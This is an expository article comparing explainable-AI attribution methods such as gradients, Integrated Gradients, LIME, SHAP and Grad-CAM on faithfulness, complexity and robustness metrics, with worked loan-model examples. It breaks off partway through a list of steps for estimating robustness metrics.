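# Comparing explainable AI methods on complexity and robustness

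## What is compared, and on which criteria

Research on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many current models have millions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. An explanation method takes a trained model and one input and returns an account of the model's output for that input. This account is usually an attribution, which gives an importance score to each feature of the input, such as each column of a table or each pixel of an image.

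Researchers have published dozens of explainable AI methods, and two methods often give features different importance scores for the same prediction. Comparative studies therefore measure properties of the explanations and rank the methods on them. They often measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses; robustness, which is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly; and complexity, which is how widely it spreads importance over the features.

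### A loan model with four features

Consumer credit is a natural example because the law already requires explanations there. A US lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that those reasons must reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

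Suppose a lender uses this invented model:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt ratio + 1 × years in job − 8 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars and the debt ratio is a percentage of income. The average applicant scores 66. One applicant scores 36, and the lender refuses the loan. The table gives three attributions for that score.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution relative to the average | Contribution relative to zero |
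|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 52 | 60 | 0.5 | −4 | +26 |
| Debt ratio | 50 | 30 | −0.4 | −8 | −20 |
| Years in job | 4 | 6 | 1 | −2 | +4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −8 | −16 | −24 |

Each contribution relative to the average is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this formula for linear models with independent features. The four contributions add up to −30, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's. The debt ratio is the second most important feature by this measure but the least important by the size of the weights. Relative to zero, income has the largest contribution. The model is fully visible and the arithmetic is correct in every column, but the columns measure different things: how far the score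 moves per unit of a feature, what separates this applicant's score from the average one, and what separates it from the score of an applicant whose values are all zero.

### The main families of explanation methods

Gradient methods score each feature using the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. They then approximated a deep network near a given image by a linear function, whose weights are the gradient. A saliency map shows the resulting scores as a heatmap over the pixels.

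The plain gradient fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x produced the entire change. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and multiplies by the distance:

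IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum to F(x) − F(x′). The usual baseline for images is black, so a pixel that is already black cannot receive any importance, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) points out. The paper's Expected Gradients method averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. On the loan model, it reproduces the contributions relative to the average.

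Removal methods change the input and record what happens to the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion, which covers parts of an image and tracks the classifier's response. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single input. LIME makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, collects the complex model's outputs, and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the copies nearest the original and whose coefficients are the attribution. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the same kind of regression, but weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, a quantity from game theory that gives each feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added to the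 input.

Class activation maps are designed for convolutional networks, which detect patterns in an image and record them in grids. Grad-CAM takes the grids of a late layer, weights each by the gradient of the class score, and adds them into one coarse heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, under a fixed rule until it reaches the input features. Attention maps exist only for Transformers and display the weights these networks compute for how strongly each part of an input draws on the other parts. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) covers all of these families in LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods for image and 3D data.

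### Why there is usually no correct explanation

Unlike a prediction, an explanation normally has no label to check it against. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that a reference answer would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. An odd heatmap may come from a poor method or, equally, from a good method applied to a model that relies on odd evidence.

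Even complete knowledge of the model does not always determine which explanation is better. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. A Shapley method switches the numbers from baseline to input one at a time. Whichever number is switched last produces the full increase, so each receives half on average. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

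Every method surveyed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) depends on choices such as what the absence of a feature means and what the input is compared with. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to these choices.

Human judgement is an imperfect substitute for a known correct explanation. Evaluators can draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution falls inside it, but the model may use the surroundings. In one case from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf on which a butterfly sat. This test would give that explanation a lower score even if the model did use the leaf. Synthetic data and simple transparent models can provide a known answer, but only for systems that researchers build for the purpose.

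### The three criteria and the reasons for them

When no correct explanation is known, researchers compare methods on criteria, which are properties that a good explanation should have. A metric is a formula for measuring a criterion, and each criterion has several metrics. Authors use different names for the criteria. Dembinsky and colleagues list seven, of which fidelity, continuity and parsimony correspond to faithfulness, robustness and low complexity. The other four are plausibility to humans, coverage, consistency across repeated runs, and efficiency.

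In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) used the philosophy of science to justify three criteria for explanations: low sensitivity, low complexity and faithfulness. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They argued for low sensitivity from Peter Lipton's view that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the system it explains. If a small change to the input does not change the model's output, the explanation should hardly change either. For low complexity, they cited Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, who defend minimal explanations containing only relevant and representative features, and added that people cannot process much information at once. For faithfulness, they drew on David-Hillel Ruben's work to argue that an explanation should capture what is relevant.

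These arguments give only qualified support to low sensitivity and low complexity as criteria. Proportional variation also implies that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, so Bhatt and colleagues compare only nearby inputs that receive the same output. The argument for minimality is that simpler explanations are easier for the reader to absorb, but an attribution that includes every feature is accurate if the model uses them all. Low complexity also has a practical justification, since a loan notice has room for only a few reasons. For low sensitivity, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, add that explanations which shift with trivial changes invite distrust and may be easier for an attacker to manipulate.

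### Measuring faithfulness by removing features

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing features and measuring how much the model's output changes. Removing a feature that the explanation ranks highly should change the output a lot. Most models cannot process an input with missing values, so in practice researchers replace the feature with a baseline value, such as black for a pixel or the average for a column.

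In the loan model, each feature is removed by replacing its value with the average. When features are removed in order of their contributions relative to the average, missed payments goes first, then debt ratio, income and years in job, and the score rises from 36 to 52, 60, 64 and 66. When they are removed in order of the size of their weights, the order is missed payments, years in job, income and debt ratio, and the score rises to 52, 54, 58 and 66. The average change from 36 over the four steps is 24.5 points for the contributions and 21.5 for the weights, so the contributions do better on this test.

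For images, this procedure is the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first and measures how fast the class score falls. The insertion test starts from an image of only baseline values and restores the most important pixels first, and the score should rise quickly. Bhatt and colleagues instead draw random sets of features of a fixed size, add up the attributions in each set, and correlate these sums with the changes in output when all the features in a set are replaced with their baseline values.

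Redundancy is one of three known weaknesses of removal tests. Suppose a model puts the probability of refusal at 0.6 if a file shows a missed payment, a debt-collection notice or both, and adds 0.3 for a high debt ratio. An applicant with all three has a probability of 0.9. Deleting the missed payment changes nothing, because the collection notice has the same effect, while deleting the debt ratio lowers the probability by 0.3. An explanation that names the debt ratio therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of deleting the named feature. But the missed payment alone gives a probability of 0.6, and the debt ratio alone only 0.3. An explanation that names the missed payment therefore scores higher on sufficiency, which measures how much of the prediction remains when only the named feature is kept. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between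 these two measures, and between each of them and a third. They conclude that choosing among the measures is a substantive decision that has to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

The choice of baseline value is a second weakness, and a more serious one for comparisons. In the loan example, the contributions relative to the average had an advantage because the test used the same averages. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. When features are removed by adding uniform random noise, the plain gradient is among the best instead. They also ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking changed markedly with the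 baseline.

The insertion ranking was steadier across 11 baselines, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score accrued while the images were still far from anything in the training data. This is the third weakness: a score may fall because information was removed, or because the network was never trained on half-blackened photographs. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information and kept the images natural. Repeating the test with different replacements is a partial remedy. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does this with two replacements and scores each method by its insertion result minus its deletion result.

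Serious comparisons still include faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call the most critical property for trustworthiness when an evaluator is in doubt.

### Why complexity and robustness cannot stand alone

An explanation can get the best possible scores for both complexity and sensitivity without using the model. For example, a lender's software could attach the same explanation to every decision, assigning 1 to missed payments and 0 to all other features. Its complexity would be as low as possible because, as Bhatt and colleagues note, the simplest explanation puts everything on one feature. Its sensitivity would be zero because it never changes. Yeh and colleagues show that a constant explanation is optimal for sensitivity in general, and call it "vacuous".

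A removal test reveals the flaw in the fixed explanation if it covers enough cases. For the applicant above, the explanation looks reasonable because missed payments did matter most. But suppose another applicant is average in everything except a debt ratio of 80%, and scores 46. Setting missed payments to the average changes nothing, while doing the same for the debt ratio recovers all 20 lost points.

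However, faithfulness tests do not make the other two criteria redundant. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) found that SHAP, LIME and a third, game-theoretic method ranked the features of a mobile-price model identically, so all three received the same deletion score of 0.980, against 0.666 for random orders. The methods differed in how strongly they concentrated importance on a few features, but a deletion test does not measure this because it uses only the order of the features.

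Improving an explanation on one criterion does not reliably improve it on another. Averaging two explanations gives a result no more sensitive than the more sensitive of the two. But if one assigns all importance to the first of two features and the other assigns it all to the second, the average splits importance evenly and has the highest possible complexity. Robustness and faithfulness are more compatible, up to a point. When Yeh and colleagues moderately smoothed explanations over neighbouring inputs, the explanations became both less sensitive and more faithful in most cases.

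### Rank correlation

Comparisons produce rankings, and a rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It ranges from −1, when the orders are exactly reversed, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose two metrics rank five explanation methods as follows.

| Method | Rank under metric 1 | Rank under metric 2 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
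| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rho uses the squared differences in rank, which sum to 4 here. With n items and no ties, rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 for the five methods. Kendall's tau uses pairs of methods. Of the ten possible pairs, the metrics rank eight in the same order and two (A with B, D with E) in opposite orders, so tau = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

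Rho and tau can differ. If metric 2 moved method A from first place to last and left the others in order, rho would drop to 0 and tau to 0.2, because rho squares the rank differences and so gives one large move more weight. High agreement between short lists can also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, eight have a rho of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so a random order would agree that closely about 7% of the time.

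The same measure, Spearman's rho, can also compare how two explanations rank features. Ranking the loan model's features by the size of their weights and by the size of their contributions relative to the average gives two rankings with a rho of only 0.2. Explanations of real models also disagree widely. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

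### The steps of a comparison

A comparison has six steps, and mistakes in the early ones pass into everything after them.

1. Choose the metrics. LATEC uses 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity, since a single metric captures only one reading of its criterion.
2. Choose the cases: the explanation methods, models, datasets and inputs, along with settings such as the baseline value. Cost limits the choice. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* measured faithfulness on 1,000 images but robustness on only 100, because the robustness metric needs so much computation.
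3. Test the metrics on dummy explanations, which are deliberately uninformative, such as random scores. A faithfulness metric that cannot tell these from real explanations has no business ranking methods.
4. Score every method with every metric. For LATEC this meant about 327,000 saliency maps and 378,000 scores.
5. Turn the scores into a ranking. Raw scores from different metrics have different scales, and Klein and colleagues compare ranks for that reason.
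6. Test whether the ranking transfers to other models, other datasets and other data types, such as from photographs to 3D scans or tables.

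## Measuring how complex an explanation is

Complexity is usually the criterion that takes the least computation to measure of the three, because most of its metrics can be calculated from the importance scores without running the model again. The three standard metrics are the entropy of the scores, the Gini index and effective complexity, and LATEC uses all three. Effective complexity has two versions, which measure different things.

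### Entropy

Bhatt and colleagues first turn each score into a share of the total. If aᵢ is the score of feature i, its share is

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

and the complexity of the explanation is the entropy of the shares:

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A feature with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the importance, and ln k when k features have equal shares and the rest have none. With d features, it is at most ln d. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would produce the same score.

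In the loan model, the contributions relative to the average were −4, −8, −2 and −16. Their shares of the total are 0.13, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.53, which give an entropy of 1.14, about the same as three features with equal shares. The contributions relative to zero have an entropy of 1.24. The weights have an entropy of 0.68, about the same as two features with equal shares, so they are the simplest of the three explanations. However, they did worse on the removal test than the contributions relative to the average.

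Units are part of the reason. If the lender records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the weight of income shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0005 and the entropy of the weights drops from 0.68 to 0.51, even though the model makes the same decisions. Contributions do not have this problem because the smaller weight multiplies a larger income. For tables whose columns have different units, the entropy of a plain gradient means little unless the features are on a common scale.

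### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its income. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of an attribution. Sort the d shares from smallest to largest and call the k-th one p₍ₖ₎. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ p₍ₖ₎ × (d − k + 0.5) / d

The Gini index is 0 when all features have equal shares and rises as the total is concentrated in fewer features. A high Gini index therefore means a sparse explanation, while high entropy means a complex one, so anyone combining the two has to reverse one first.

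Chalasani and colleagues give 1 as the Gini index of an explanation with a single non-zero score, but their formula yields 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features. The difference is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels. With four features, however, the highest possible value is 0.75, so Gini indices from a small table and from an image are not directly comparable.

### Effective complexity and the threshold count

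Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, proposed two measures. The first is the number of features with a non-zero score. The second, effective complexity, is the number of top-ranked features needed to preserve the prediction.

To compute effective complexity, an evaluator ranks the features by absolute score, fixes the top k at their actual values and lets all the others vary. The model's output then moves away from the original prediction y*, and a loss function ℓ measures by how much. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which the expected loss stays below a chosen tolerance ε:

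k* = smallest k such that E[ℓ(y*, f(x)) | top k features fixed] < ε

The result depends on ε, the loss, and how the free features vary. These features can vary independently of the fixed ones, or only in combinations that are likely given the fixed values.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the measure on a function with a known formula:

f(x) = ⅔e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

The function takes six inputs and ignores the last two. The plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients all gave non-zero scores to exactly the four inputs the function uses, so counting non-zero scores does not distinguish them. Effective complexity was 3 for the first two methods, because x₃ is 0.99 at the chosen point, and fixing it there makes the two terms containing x₂ nearly cancel, so x₂ can vary with little effect on the output. It was 4 for Integrated Gradients, because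 that method ranked x₀, which matters a lot, below both x₂ and x₃. For random scores it was 6.

Effective complexity therefore also tests faithfulness, because an explanation that ranks the features badly needs more of them to keep the prediction steady. The fixed loan explanation always gives missed payments all the importance, so its entropy is 0 for every applicant. But for the applicant whose only unusual feature is a debt ratio of 80%, holding missed payments constant does not keep the score steady, so more features must be held constant until the debt ratio is among them.

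A second trial used a news item about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea, which a neural network had classified by topic. All three methods gave non-zero scores to 25 words or symbols. Effective complexity was 17 for the gradient, 13 for the gradient times the input, and 6 for Integrated Gradients. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez then kept each method's top words and replaced the others with random ones. The network still chose the same topic for 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts, so the six words from Integrated Gradients preserved the prediction about as well as the gradient's 17. Because the trial used only one text and one model, it is more useful as an illustration of the measure than as evidence of which method is best.

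Software sometimes defines effective complexity differently. An older description of Quantus, a toolkit of XAI metrics, on the Python software repository PyPI defines it as the number of absolute scores above a threshold. This is closer to the other measure in the original paper, the number of non-zero scores, but with a cut-off above zero. Computing it doesn't involve running the model, so it no longer reflects faithfulness, and it is always 1 for the fixed loan explanation.

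*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that process documents, includes both quantities under separate names. Its effective complexity is the relative variance of the model's output when the input is perturbed, and a different metric gives the fraction of features above a threshold. LATEC's effective complexity is probably the threshold count, because its code builds partly on Quantus, and Klein and colleagues remark that all three of their complexity metrics favour methods that concentrate on the smallest set of single pixels. Readers who see the term in a table of results have to check the code or the appendix to know what it means.

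### Two explanations compared

Explanations A and B are of a model with four features. A has the shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and B has (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

| Measure | A | B | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 0.94 | 0.69 | B |
| Gini index (higher is simpler) | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| Number of shares above 0.05 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Number of shares above 0.2 | 1 | 2 | A |

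Which explanation is simpler by the count depends only on the threshold. The three minor features of A count in full at 0.05 and are left out at 0.2. Entropy and the Gini index have no threshold, and B is simpler by both measures.

The Gini index and entropy can also disagree. An explanation with the shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05) has a Gini index of 0.475, which makes it simpler than A, but an entropy of 0.97, which makes it more complex. The two metrics rank explanations differently only when the explanations are close in complexity, so a small gap on one metric is weak evidence that one method is simpler than another.

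The original effective complexity does not appear in the table because nobody can calculate it from the shares. It needs the model.

### Signs, scale and the number of features

All these metrics discard the sign of a score. An explanation in which two features both push towards refusal gets the same complexity value as one in which they push in opposite directions, although a reader may find the second harder to follow.

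Taking absolute values is still safer than dropping the negative scores, as some methods do when they produce a heatmap. The loan contributions relative to zero were +26 for income, −20 for debt ratio, +4 for years in job and −24 for missed payments. Their entropy is 1.24 with absolute values but 0.39 if only the positive scores are kept. The explanation then looks much simpler, but it omits the two features that counted against the applicant, which a refusal notice has to name. Comparing methods that keep negative scores with methods that remove them therefore partly measures this difference in processing. Colour images involve a similar choice, because adding a pixel's red, green and blue scores before taking absolute values lets positive and negative scores cancel.

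Multiplying every score by ten can change the threshold count but not the entropy or the Gini index, which depend only on each pixel's share of the total. The Quantus documentation for the Gini metric lists division by the largest score as a default. This step doesn't affect the Gini index, but it can reverse the result of a threshold count. For example, a useless heatmap might give equal importance to all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Each pixel's share is about 0.00002, so no pixel exceeds a threshold of 0.05 and the map appears perfectly simple. After division by the largest score, every pixel has the value 1 and the count is 50,176.

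Some evaluators divide the entropy by its maximum, ln d, to get a number between 0 and 1. A's entropy becomes 0.68 and B's becomes 0.50. The division doesn't change the ranking when every method scores the same features, because all entropies are divided by the same constant. DEEL's *Complexity*, which documents the entropy metric in another toolkit, gives the formula without the division.

Dividing entropy by ln d can reverse the order of two explanations when their inputs differ in size. An explanation that spreads its importance evenly over all ten columns of a table has an entropy of 2.3, and one that spreads it evenly over 100 pixels of the image above has an entropy of 4.6. After division, these values become 1 and 0.43. The undivided figure reflects how many features a reader has to take in, while the divided one reflects how selective the explanation is relative to the number of features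 available. The same problem arises within a single image if one method scores pixels and another scores larger patches.

### Pixels that lie together

None of the three formulas uses the position of a feature. Four adjacent pixels have the same entropy (ln 4, or 1.39), Gini index and threshold count as four pixels in the corners of the image, but a viewer sees one spot in the first case and four in the second.

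In LATEC's rankings for 2D images, LRP ranked first of 17 methods for low complexity under every metric, and Integrated Gradients ranked third. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 12, and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of several layers, had an average rank of 15.7. This order looked wrong to Klein and colleagues because the class activation maps and attention maps were more localised and less noisy.

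The size of Grad-CAM's grid cells explains the result. In ResNet-50, a common image network, Grad-CAM uses final grids of 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224-pixel image, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. A map that highlights one cell evenly has an entropy of ln 1,024, or about 6.9. A map that evenly highlights 100 pixels scattered across the image has an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6, so it ranks as much simpler.

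LRP's first place is no clear advantage either. Klein and colleagues attribute it to the method's tendency to assign scores to very few pixels, which also leaves out important pixels and lowers its faithfulness. They suspect that the metrics work acceptably on small images like the handwritten digits they were first presented with, but not on larger ones. They judged the maps by eye and did not test whether people find compact regions easier to understand, which they call debatable. They advise reading complexity results for images with caution and developing new metrics or running user studies.

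One possible fix is to combine the scores within each region before calculating complexity. *DocXEval* does this for documents, computing all its complexity metrics on groups of features instead of single ones. If the image in the example above were divided into patches and treated this way, four adjacent pixels inside one patch would have an entropy of 0, while the four corner pixels would still have an entropy of 1.39.

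But the result now depends on the patches. If the small square lies where four patches meet, its entropy is 1.39 again. Patches that follow the outlines of objects avoid some of these problems, but drawing them requires another model or algorithm, which introduces its own errors.

In *NObSP*, which introduces a new explanation method, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) made a related change to their faithfulness test. For class activation maps, they deleted whole regions because the maps are too coarse for single-pixel deletion. They kept a sparseness score for both images and tables, but warn that no single metric is neutral across families of methods.

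Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argued earlier that one metric could hardly suit both LIME, which scores patches of an image, and methods that score pixels. They compare the features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar, and propose evaluating the two separately. Changing the features can simplify an explanation even when the method stays the same. For example, "debt ratio between 40% and 60%" is a coarser feature than "debt ratio 50%", so an explanation that uses it applies to many more applicants.

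They measured this simplification with mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. Their test model was a decision tree that used ten measurements of handwriting to assign samples from the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript, to one of 12 copyists. Replacing the measurements with ranges cut the features' information about the original data from 8.80 to 0.92, but their information about the tree's prediction fell only from 0.49 to 0.41. LIME's explanation of one sample stayed mostly in line with the tree's real rules. When they instead overwrote three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value, the features kept as much information about the prediction as before (0.51), but LIME got the direction of several effects wrong in that sample. Average figures for the features therefore do not guarantee a correct explanation of an individual case.

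### Rules and trees

Some explanations are small models rather than lists of scores, and researchers usually measure their complexity by size. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) lists the number of rules, the depth of a decision tree and the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model.

These counts are useful only for comparing models of the same type. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) points out that ten coefficients are not equivalent to ten tree nodes. It recommends decision complexity, which Jo and colleagues define as the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. This number can be much smaller than the model's total size. For example, a full tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions has 31 nodes, but it uses only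 four questions to assess a loan applicant.

Ahmed and Alpkoçak (2022), in *A quantitative evaluation of explainable AI methods*, used decision trees to measure the complexity of attributions. They trained a network to sort 6,900 medical abstracts into 23 classes of disease, computed importance scores with SHAP and LIME, and trained a decision tree on each method's scores. The tree for SHAP was shallower, so they concluded that SHAP is less complex. But the depth of such a tree mainly reflects how easily the scores separate the 23 classes. Scores spread over hundreds of words could still separate the classes in a few steps, so tree depth does not measure how much a reader of a single explanation has to take in.

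### Whether shorter explanations help people

Low complexity is supposed to make explanations easier for people to understand, but none of the formulas measures understanding. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want from explanations, calls entropy convenient to compute but expresses doubt that it matches how people think of complexity. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez offer their own metrics as a guide to choosing a method for a given task, but not as a replacement for user studies. Researchers can save time and money by using the metrics to narrow down the explanations they show to participants.

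Evidence from controlled experiments that shorter explanations help people is mixed. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Participants who could see a model's coefficients were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

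*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage et al., 2019) varied the kind of complexity in sets of rules. Participants used the rules to work out a prediction, check a suggested one, and decide whether a change in the input would alter the answer. Newly defined concepts in the rules hurt their performance more than repeated variables did, and this pattern held across the three tasks and both subject areas.

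Both experiments concern models and rules that people can read directly, so they apply only indirectly to saliency maps. They support limiting the number of features when the reader's task is to predict what a model will do. Neither gives a reason to prefer an entropy of 0.69 to one of 0.94. Lage's result also suggests that the kind of items in an explanation can matter as much as their number.

### How training changes complexity

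The complexity of an explanation also depends on the model it explains. Chalasani and colleagues showed this with adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. Each training step shifts an example's features by up to ε in the direction that most worsens the model's prediction, and then trains the model on the shifted example.

The effect is easiest to see in a model with a single layer, such as logistic regression. Write y for the correct class, which is +1 or −1, and w for the weights. Ordinary training minimises a loss g(−y Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ), which falls as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. The worst shift moves every feature by ε against the correct class, and the loss becomes

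g(ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| − y Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)

During adversarial training, an attacker can exploit any non-zero weight to increase the loss. Chalasani and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the data and the loss, that a training step on average shrinks the weights of features whose association with the correct class is weaker than ε. In the model they analyze, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline value, so a weight near zero produces a score near zero.

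The proof covers only single-layer models, but results from experiments on deep networks were consistent with it. The table shows the average rise in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients compared with ordinary training. It includes L1 regularisation, the usual way to obtain sparse weights, which penalises their absolute size. The experiments used deep networks for the first three datasets, which contain images, and logistic regression for the last two, which contain tabular data.

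| Dataset | Gini rise, adversarial training | Accuracy lost (%) | Gini rise, L1 regularisation | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The explanation method is the same throughout, so the change comes from the model. A rise of 0.06 is slightly more than the gap between explanations A and B. On the two tabular datasets, L1 regularisation did almost as well as adversarial training, as the theory for single-layer models suggests. It had little effect on the image datasets, so in deep networks the sparser explanations do not seem to come simply from sparser weights. A second attribution method, DeepSHAP, gave similar results on the two datasets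 of small greyscale images.

The data also affect how sparse an explanation is. Most of an MNIST image is black, and explanations of an ordinary model for it are already sparse, which is why Chalasani and colleagues report increases in the Gini index instead of raw values. Researchers therefore cannot rank methods by comparing Gini indices from studies that used different models or datasets. To compare two methods on complexity, they have to apply both to the same trained models and inputs.

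Adversarial training is also linked to the robustness of explanations. For single-layer models, Chalasani and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty, which grows when small shifts in the input produce large Integrated Gradients of the loss. They use this penalty as a stand-in for unstable explanations.

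## Measuring how much an explanation changes with the input

Some explanations change a lot when the input hardly changes. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a viewer can hardly see the difference. The network still classified the dog as a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the saliency map looked very different.

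Robustness metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes. Common metrics differ in how they calculate the distance between two explanations and in what, if anything, they divide that distance by. These differences can reverse a ranking of explanation methods.

### Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity

Write a(x) for the explanation of input x, z for a changed version of x, and ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

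max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖a(z) − a(x)‖, over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ r

Bhatt and colleagues, who count only neighbours with the same output, also require them to be points from the dataset. They add average sensitivity, which weights each neighbour by a probability P centred on x and allows any distance measure D:

average sensitivity(x) = ∫ D(a(x), a(z)) P(z) dz, over all neighbours z

Methods can rank differently on the maximum, which describes the worst case, and the average, which describes the typical case. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 32 datasets. It compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output. The table shows the results for cases that every model got wrong, in the band where models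 had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) of 80–85%.

| Method | Average sensitivity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.120 | 0.308 |
| Feature ablation | 0.268 | 12.798 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.105 | 2.989 |

Feature ablation is more stable than Kernel SHAP on average but much less stable in the worst case, where its highest value was 72.6. Some of the other figures need caution. For cases in the highest band that every model got right, LIME has an average sensitivity of 0.374 but a max-sensitivity of 0.344. A maximum cannot be lower than the mean of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have been computed with different random draws or settings.

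### The local Lipschitz estimate

A change in the explanation is more serious if a smaller change in the input caused it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore divide one by the other:

Lipschitz estimate(x) = max ‖a(z) − a(x)‖ / ‖z − x‖, over all z within a radius ε of x

The name comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz continuous if this ratio never exceeds some fixed number. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict the ratio to nearby inputs because nobody expects very different inputs to have similar explanations. They use the estimate only to compare methods and do not consider any single value ideal.

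Yeh and colleagues note that max-sensitivity cannot exceed the exact Lipschitz value times the radius. A method with a low Lipschitz value therefore has a low max-sensitivity, but the reverse is not always true.

### How to estimate the metrics

Nobody can check every input within a radius, so evaluators estimate the metrics from a sample:

1. Explain the original input x.
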